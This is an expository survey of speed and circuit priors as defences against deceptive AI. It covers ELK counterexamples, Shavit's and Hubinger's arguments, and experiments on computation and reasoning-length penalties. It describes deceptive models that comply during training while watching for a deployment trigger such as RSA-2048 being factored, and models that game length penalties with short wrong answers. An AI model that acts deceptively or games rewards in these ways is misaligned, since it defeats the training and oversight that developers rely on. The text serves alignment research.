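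Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest reporter. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system simulates the evaluator. Something besides the answers has to favor the direct translator, such as a prior over how the reporter computes them.

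A penalty on computation can favor the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even a simple question. But translation can also take many steps if the predictor is large. Suppose simulating the person takes 10^9 steps, and the translator has to examine a thousandth of the predictor's variables, at one step each. If the predictor has 10^10 variables, translation takes 10^7 steps and the penalty favors the translator. If it has 10^13, translation takes 10^10 steps and the penalty favors the simulator.

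Christiano, Cotra and Xu saw a possible way around this. Nobody can draw every correct conclusion from complicated evidence, so a human simulator makes fewer mistakes if it computes for longer. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, and this advantage might grow as the predictor grows.

The advantage disappears if the training questions are too easy, because the human simulator can answer them all with a fixed amount of computation. Making them harder helps only if the direct translator can still answer them. Both might fail on an encrypted message, for instance. Direct translation also has to be an easier way to save time than any small improvement to the human simulator. The three authors could not rule out that some set of questions meets these conditions, and they thought this counterexample left more hope than their earlier ones.

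Their example uses the Game of Life. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects such as gliders. To report an object, the direct translator has to store the object's pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell. The human simulator needs only rough rules for how objects move and change. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is both shorter and faster, so the prior favors it at every λ, and it probably has fewer gates.

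A more elaborate penalty also counts the predictor's computation of every variable the reporter uses, which should favor reading the diamond's position over waiting for the finished video. But this can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, and will then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the AI can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it establishes either fact saves time but gives the wrong answer.

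In 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, several fail if human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video looks the same. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

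### The circuit distillation prior

A direct translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world, so it works only with that predictor, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces the same video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, but found that a human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it has and giving nonsense answers for any other. Hubinger and Kate Woolverton found an even easier way to avoid it by checking only the predictor's size.

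They responded with what they call the circuit distillation prior. It counts the reporter's gates and adds the number of bits needed to identify the predictor, given that the reporter answers the training questions correctly with it. Up to a constant, they approximate the total as

gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor that the reporter works with

The reporter with the lower total has more weight. Both terms are in gates, so the formula still has no constant to tune.

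For example, suppose the predictor has 10 million gates, of which 1 million model the person. A human simulator of 4 million gates needs only the model of the person, so its total is 4 − 1 = 3 million. A direct translator of 12 million gates needs the whole predictor, so its total is 12 − 10 = 2 million. Circuit size alone would favor the human simulator by 8 million gates, but the distillation prior favors the translator by 1 million. The prior subtracts 9 million more gates for the translator than for the simulator, because 9 million gates of the predictor don't model the person. A translator of more than 13 million gates would therefore lose to this simulator.

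The size trick relies on the approximation. Knowing only a predictor's size barely helps to identify it, so checking the size has no benefit under the original formula. Comparing the predictor with a stored copy doesn't help either, because each gate checked adds about one gate to the reporter's size, which cancels the one-gate benefit of checking it. Hubinger and Woolverton could not rule out a test that confirms the whole predictor from a few of its results. They thought such a test was hard to construct, and that their prior would be an improvement even if one existed.

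### Limited training as a penalty on time

The vault's reporters have no goals of their own. A deceptive model does, and it performs well in training only so that training will leave its goals alone, much as a malign hypothesis predicts well to gain weight. Yonadav Shavit compared three kinds of program in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022):

| Program | What it stores | What it computes for each task |
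|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal that fits the training task | How to do the task |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Why it should comply, what the task rewards, and how to do it |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The test, and how to do the task |

The test might be whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so the prior favors the honest one however it weighs length against computation time. The simple deceptive program is shorter but has to work out the training goal again for every task.

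Suppose storing that goal takes 1,000 bits, the task takes 2^30 steps, and working out the goal takes another 2^30. The honest program wins if λ is above 1,000, or if c is above about 9 × 10^−7 bits per step for a single task. The logarithmic penalty again needs a large λ because the rival is only twice as slow.

Shavit's intuition is that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider many wrong answers first. As rough evidence, Shavit points to chess programs, where matching a few years of human improvements to the methods takes an exponential increase in computing power. Training also has to search for such improvements, and it needs more attempts to find a faster internal method because that method takes more bits to specify. Shavit thinks this may keep the exchange rate between length and time within a natural range.

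A limited compute budget also penalizes slow models without anyone adding a penalty. If a developer doubles the computation for each training example, the same budget covers only half as many examples. Shavit suggests starting with a small number of passes through the network for each action and raising it slowly until the model performs well. At each setting, training favors the simplest program that finishes in time. Any deceptive program has to do the honest program's work plus its own, so the honest one should be the first to fit within the limit as it rises.

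Like Cohen's rising floor, this works only if the increases are small enough. If the honest program needs 40 passes and the deceptive one needs 50, going up by 5 passes at a time lets the honest program qualify alone. Going from 35 to 50 lets both qualify, and the deceptive one is simpler. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of these proposals, adds that "good performance" has no sharp threshold and that the procedure probably requires too much computation to be competitive.

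Hubinger objected that choosing the fastest network that fits the training data would hurt accuracy. As researchers increase the size of a neural network, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes where the network is barely large enough to fit its training data perfectly. If size stands for speed, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at this peak, where error is worst. Shavit replied that some natural amount of speed penalty wouldn't hurt performance much, and that faster models could train on many more examples. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* gives Hubinger's view that favoring models that use less computation would reduce performance too much to be a viable strategy.

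Hubinger also partly answered the objection. Networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so penalizing depth might do little harm. But a designer who penalizes depth instead of size loses the automatic balance between length and time.

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese compares penalties on maximum and average computation. If the hardest task takes 1,000 steps and an easy one takes 100, a model can spend 900 steps scheming during the easy task without raising its maximum. A penalty on average computation would count those steps. Circuit size is closer to a maximum, because the circuit must have enough gates for the hardest input.

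### Remembering the goal

Shavit's comparison assumes that a deceptive program starts from scratch on each task. If it can carry memories from one task to the next, it can work out the training goal once and look it up afterwards. Hubinger notes that the speed penalty then applies to little more than the lookup. In the example above, 2^30 steps spread over a million tasks add only about 1,100 steps to each, so a penalty on average time would need c to be about 0.9. At that rate, the honest program's penalty for the task itself would be a billion bits.

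This works only if the memory is separate from the program. A deceptive program that stored the training goal in its own code would incur a penalty for those bits, as the honest one does. Shavit agreed that a speed prior may have no effect on models with memory across tasks, and recommended that developers avoid building such models.

Even without memory, the extra work might be small. A commenter argued that a capable optimizer would discover what its task rewards while doing it. Shavit replied that the honest program could then also derive the goal instead of storing it, which would remove its disadvantage in length.

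### A fast search that favors simple methods

A penalty on circuit size applies to the whole circuit, including any search for methods inside it. When tasks vary a lot, the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a suitable method for each task, because building in every method would take too many gates. Hubinger argues that such a search wouldn't look for the fastest method, since the time spent searching also counts.

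Suppose testing a candidate takes 100 steps, and the search has found an adequate method that takes 100 steps to run. A method that took 50 would save only 50 steps, fewer than it takes to test one more candidate. The quickest search therefore stops at the first adequate method it finds. Methods with short descriptions tend to come up first, so the inner search favors them even though the outer prior favors speed. If short methods tend to be deceptive, the outer prior's preference for speed no longer protects against deception.

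Hubinger sketched a proof of this in an earlier essay on minimal circuits. If a search could produce a deceptive model for some task, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Shavit doesn't fully accept the proof, and Colognese thinks the situation is unlikely. The construction shows that a small circuit isn't necessarily safe, but it doesn't show how often real tasks lead to deceptive ones.

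Hubinger doubts that the problem is specific to speed priors. The simplest search program needn't use the same standard of simplicity as the prior that selected it, so a simplicity prior can also fail to control an inner search. James Lucassen, who studied the problem under Hubinger, noted that simple searches may also favor speed. A Levin-style search, which runs many programs in turn, takes less code than a search that keeps track of which programs never finish, and it finds fast programs sooner. Losing control of the inner search is more serious for a speed prior, because the speed prior was supposed to counteract the preference for short descriptions.

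Lucassen tried to make the preference for speed carry over to a circuit's parts by forbidding any gate from sending its output to more than one place. The circuit is then a tree whose parts cannot share work. If one part were larger than its task required, replacing it with a smaller version would shrink the whole circuit, so in the smallest tree every part is as small as possible. However, the circuit has to recompute a result each time it needs it. A calculation with 30 stages, each of which uses the previous result twice, would need more than 500 million copies of the first stage. Lucassen thought this recomputation would make such circuits uncompetitive and might also make them generalize worse.

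Hubinger once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models but later concluded that it does not, and turned to experiments on trained models.

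## What happens in neural networks when computation is penalized

Researchers have penalized computation in many neural networks, mostly to make them more efficient to run. Unlike a speed prior, these penalties usually don't depend on program length, because the network has a fixed number of weights. They depend on the number of steps the network takes on each input, where one step is a whole pass through some of its layers and may involve billions of operations. Training adjusts the weights gradually to reduce the sum of prediction error and time penalty, and it can miss the best trade-off between them.

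Most of these penalties grow in proportion to the number of steps, like a per-step penalty on total time.

### Adaptive computation time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that can run the same layer several times on one input. After each step the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once these numbers add up to 0.99. Its answer is a weighted average of the answers from all the steps. Such a network tends to compute for as long as it can, so Graves added a fixed penalty per step to the training loss.

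One task was to tell whether a list of 64 values, some of them zero, contained an odd number of 1s. Graves trained 20 networks at each of many computation penalties between 0.0001 and 1. Networks limited to one step were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%.

The loss uses natural logarithms, so a penalty of 0.03 per step is about 0.043 bits. A correct answer lowers the loss by one bit compared with a guess, which offsets the penalty for about 23 steps. At a penalty of 0.1 it offsets about seven steps, and at a penalty of 1 it doesn't offset even one. Later work solved the same task in about three steps. So if a penalty between 0.03 and 0.1 hurt accuracy, it was probably because training failed to find a good solution, not because the penalty for such a solution outweighed its benefit.

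| Task | Error with one step per input | Error with variable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | almost 40% | below 5% at charges up to 0.03 |
| Chains of up to 10 logic operations | about 20% | near zero at charges up to 0.01 |
| Sorting up to 15 numbers | about 12% | about 6% at the best charge |

The best sorting networks used about nine times as much computation as those limited to one step. On a fourth task, adding numbers of up to five digits, networks succeeded at every penalty level, and those with higher penalties needed fewer training examples. When networks predicted the next character of Wikipedia text, extra steps barely helped and the penalty made little difference.

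Too high a penalty hurt performance most on hard inputs. On the odd-or-even task, networks that were penalized too heavily took about the same number of steps however many values they had to count, and their error rose sharply as the number of values increased. With intermediate penalties, networks took more steps on harder inputs. Graves describes the method as quite sensitive to the size of the penalty and gives no general way to choose it.

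Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but training produced networks that avoided the penalty. They put most of their stopping probability on the first step but kept running, and their final outputs were large enough to dominate the weighted average despite their small weight.

### PonderNet

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the flat penalty with one based on how far the network's distribution of stopping times departs from a target distribution. In the target, the chance of stopping is the same at every step, so a 10% chance means 10 steps on average.

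This penalty adds a fixed amount for each step and subtracts a bonus for spreading the stopping time over many steps. The amount per step is −log2(0.9), or 0.15 bits, when the chance of stopping at each step is 10%, and 3.3 bits when the chance is 90%. A separate coefficient sets the weight of the whole penalty in training.

PonderNet solved the odd-or-even task at every setting tried except 90%, where the target averages about one step. Its usable range was much wider than that of Graves's method on the same task. With a target of 10 steps, PonderNet settled on about three.

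Banino and colleagues also tested PonderNet on harder inputs than it had seen, training it on lists with up to 48 nonzero values and testing it on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and raised its average to about five steps, while Graves's method was no more accurate than guessing. The two methods also differ in how they combine answers and compute training updates, so the penalty may not explain the gap. But the result does show that a network can learn a general rule when computation time is penalized, and then take more steps when the input requires them.

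### Networks that reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs one small block of layers repeatedly. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026), such networks learned to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and were then tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits.

One comparison closely matches the earlier example of a loop and its unrolled version. A three-layer block run 20 times and an ordinary 60-layer transformer both perform 60 layers of computation in sequence, but the ordinary transformer has 20 times as many layers of weights. It learned the training lengths but failed on slightly longer numbers, while the best looped networks stayed accurate on much longer ones. The test favored the looped networks, because it counted an answer as correct if any number of loops within a set range produced it.

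Kuo and colleagues compared 10, 15 and 20 loops and found that more loops extended accuracy to longer numbers on average but made the results less consistent. With 20 loops, accuracy on the longer numbers had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.5 for the 60-layer transformer. Some runs that did well in training failed on numbers only slightly longer than those they were trained on. Varying the number of loops at random during training reduced this spread, though too much variation lowered accuracy. These experiments changed a limit on steps instead of penalizing each step, and they suggest that a tight limit can reduce a network's ability to extrapolate.

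Ouro is a family of language models that can loop up to four times for each token, a word or piece of a word. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) explains that Ouro's developers gave every stopping point equal prior weight so that stopping would depend on difficulty rather than on a general preference for speed.

In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately the smallest Ouro model answers when it has to stop early. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

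| Test | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 70.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.8 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 36.4 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 16.2 | 43.4 | 47.1 |

Going from four loops to three doesn't lower scores much on any test. Going down to two lowers them far more on the last three tests, which take several steps of reasoning. Those tests also require the model to write out its answer, whereas HellaSwag and MMLU are scored only by comparing the probabilities of given options, so some of the loss may come from worse writing.

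When each token could stop at its own point, the model averaged 2.63 loops and scored 58.0% on four tests with written answers. That was well above its 35.8% with exactly two loops and slightly below its 60.5% with exactly three.

Even so, most tokens stopped after two or three loops regardless of difficulty, and almost none stopped after one. Mishra and colleagues blame the training objective, which pushed each token separately toward a wide spread of stopping points. They propose applying that pressure only to the average over many tokens, so that easy tokens can stop early and hard ones late.

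### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes another pass through the network, so longer outputs take more computation. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers, and many also reduce the reward for longer outputs.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested the simplest version of a computation penalty on a billion-parameter model. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points for each token.

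| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 | 29.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 | 39.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 | 17.7 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 | 16.6 |

This trade raised the reward but was a poor one for a user. On GSM8K, training reduced accuracy by a third, from 0.539 to 0.356, and reduced the penalty from 0.392 to 0.147. The average reward, which is accuracy minus the penalty, therefore rose by about 40%, from 0.147 to 0.209.

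With this penalty, a correct answer of more than 200 tokens receives less reward than an immediate wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that a model can learn to exploit this by giving short, wrong answers instead of trying to solve the problems.

In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) avoided that incentive by penalizing length only in correct answers, and never by enough to make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. They also compared each answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem, so hard problems could have longer solutions. They proved that this penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealized model that can learn any response.

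In practice, the penalty slightly reduced accuracy. At a strength of 0.1, a model with 7 billion parameters used 30% fewer tokens on MATH500 and lost one percentage point of accuracy. At 0.2, it used about a third fewer tokens on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and lost two points. At 0.4, answers shortened very quickly and performance dropped further. Arora and Zanette think the model had no time to adapt.

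Their training lasted only 100 steps. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, applied the same kind of penalty for 800 steps at a strength of 0.2. AIME accuracy was about 41%, the same as without a penalty, but MATH500 accuracy was 60.5% instead of 87.2%. So in this case the penalty reduced accuracy on the easier problems, and a setting that looked safe after a short run did harm over a longer one.

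Li and colleagues proposed multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. At a strength of 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, while a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. They varied the strength on a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Penalty strength | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per AIME answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% |
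| No penalty | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% |
| 1 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% |

This model did better on both tests with a moderate penalty than with none. When Li and colleagues subtracted the penalty instead, every strength they tried made the model worse at the task.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in three models, using up to three penalties at many strengths. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length, in programming as well as mathematics. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a penalty that brought its answers to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, when its answers averaged over 12,000 tokens.

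Past the peak, the answer a model gave most often over many attempts kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, but individual attempts differed from it more often. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, two of the models had not reached a peak, and their accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and from 13.3% to 21.5% as their answers got longer. Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength differed between models and between types of penalty, so nobody can simply copy it from one system to another.

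When a penalty on computation ignores difficulty, accuracy usually falls on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed. One remedy, used in *Learning When to Stop* (2025) for models that reason in hidden steps instead of words, is to penalize length only on problems that the model usually gets right and reward length on the others.

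### Whether unfamiliar problems suffer more

The results on unfamiliar problems are mixed. In the experiment with the simple penalty, accuracy fell by 47% on GSM-Hard, the test least like the training data, compared with 34% on GSM8K and about 15% on the other two tests. But GSM-Hard was also the hardest test, so difficulty alone could explain the larger drop.

Aggarwal and Welleck (*L1*, 2025) trained a model on mathematics problems to reason for a requested number of tokens. Its average score was about 1% lower than that of a comparable model without length control, with most of the loss on AIME. On graduate-level science questions and law-school admission questions, which this training did not include, it matched the comparable model at similar lengths.

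On most of the tests, each doubling of the reasoning length added about the same amount of accuracy. If that held at every length, a fixed penalty per doubling would make longer reasoning worthwhile either at every length or at none. A fixed penalty per token would instead favor one length, because each doubling would add twice as large a penalty as the one before.

Penalized models sometimes improve on unfamiliar subjects. *ExpThink* (2026) shortened a small model's reasoning on mathematics, and its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 44.2% on MMLU and from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, so some of the gain there may come from the model finishing more of its answers. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) also found that concise reasoning learned in other domains carried over to programming,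 although very strict length limits made training collapse.

A new subject is a weak test for shortcuts, however. The unrolled loop and the neighboring-spheres program fail because a pattern in the training data stops holding. The patterns that a model learned from mathematics problems may all still hold on a science exam. The addition and odd-or-even experiments used longer inputs than those in training, so they tested for something closer to the failures that a speed prior might cause.

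### Double descent

The experiments so far kept the network's size fixed and varied the number of steps. Hubinger's objection from double descent concerns size. If smaller networks are faster, a speed prior would select the network at the peak of the error curve.

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* replied that double-descent experiments mostly widen the layers rather than add more, so speed hardly changes. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, which takes a million multiplications. Doubling the width raises this to four million. A machine that does one multiplication at a time needs four times as long, but one that does them all in parallel needs almost no extra time.

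The reply therefore works for a penalty on depth but not for one on total operations. Hubinger had already acknowledged this in the essay, noting that a designer who penalizes only depth gives up about half of the possible speed priors.

The argument Hubinger used also applies to a prior that measures description length by counting weights. A wider network has more weights, so this prior would choose the same badly sized network. Yet very large networks generalize well, which suggests that the number of weights is a poor measure of how simple a trained network's behavior is.

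### Networks' own preference for simple functions

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this in networks that take seven bits and output one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and a ten-layer network can represent nearly all of them. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times, recorded the resulting functions, and measured each function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. Simple functions appeared exponentially more often than complex ones.

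Drawing the weights from a wider range weakened this bias. Networks trained on 64 of the inputs were tested on the other 64. Those with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. About 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner with no preference among them did no better than chance.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, or about 83 bits. That was not enough for good generalization, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks that generalized well, the bias against complex functions increased fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth, much as a weight of 2^−L does in the Solomonoff prior.

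All of these networks used ten layers regardless of the function they computed, so Mingard and colleagues found a preference for simple functions rather than fast ones. This preference works against memorization without any time penalty. In Christiano's argument, a preference for short descriptions also gives malign hypotheses their advantage, but a ten-layer network has too few sequential steps to simulate a universe.

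*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It compares ways of reasoning by how few trainable parameters a model needs to reach a set accuracy on its training problems. Writing and running a program needed the fewest, about 1.5 million in a 4-billion-parameter model, and also did best on unfamiliar problems. The measure excludes running time, including the programs' own.

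The experiments suggest that general solutions tend to need few weights but many steps. The looped adders needed a twentieth as many layers of weights as the 60-layer transformer, and the odd-or-even networks needed several steps because one wasn't enough. Memorized answers take many weights and few steps, which is why language models began learning general patterns when they ran out of storage. A penalty on steps therefore doesn't push a network toward a rule over a table, and it favors the table if the network can vary its number of steps.

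### Whether misbehavior takes extra computation

All of these results measure how much a penalty reduces accuracy, which bears on the generalization side of the trade-off. They don't show whether a model with hidden goals would need more steps than an honest one, as Shavit's argument requires. A direct test could train an honest model and a deceptive one to do equally well on the same tasks, then reduce the steps available to both. If Shavit is right, the deceptive model's performance should fall first, unless it can remember its plan from one task to the next.

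Some related evidence comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, who tested how shortening a model's reasoning affects its behavior. They used 400 harmful requests and a set of harmful tasks that require planning and tools. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model:

| Method of shortening | Safe responses to harmful requests | Completion of harmful tasks |
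|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| Training with a length target (L1) | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| An instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| Removing tokens (TokenSkip) | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Training designed to preserve safety | 65.0% | 55.4% |

Every method made the model's responses to harmful requests somewhat less safe, though three of the four slightly reduced its completion of harmful tasks. On another model, the training designed to preserve safety raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on how a developer shortens the reasoning. The results count against assuming that a model with less time to think will behave better, although obeying a harmful request is different from deceiving a developer.

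A developer can also penalize hidden computation while leaving written reasoning alone. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) adds a possible exit at every fifth layer of a language model and trains the model to use as few layers per token as it can without failing its task. This is meant to move reasoning out of the layers and into text that people can read. A penalty on the length of that text creates the opposite incentive, because it penalizes the readable part of the computation.
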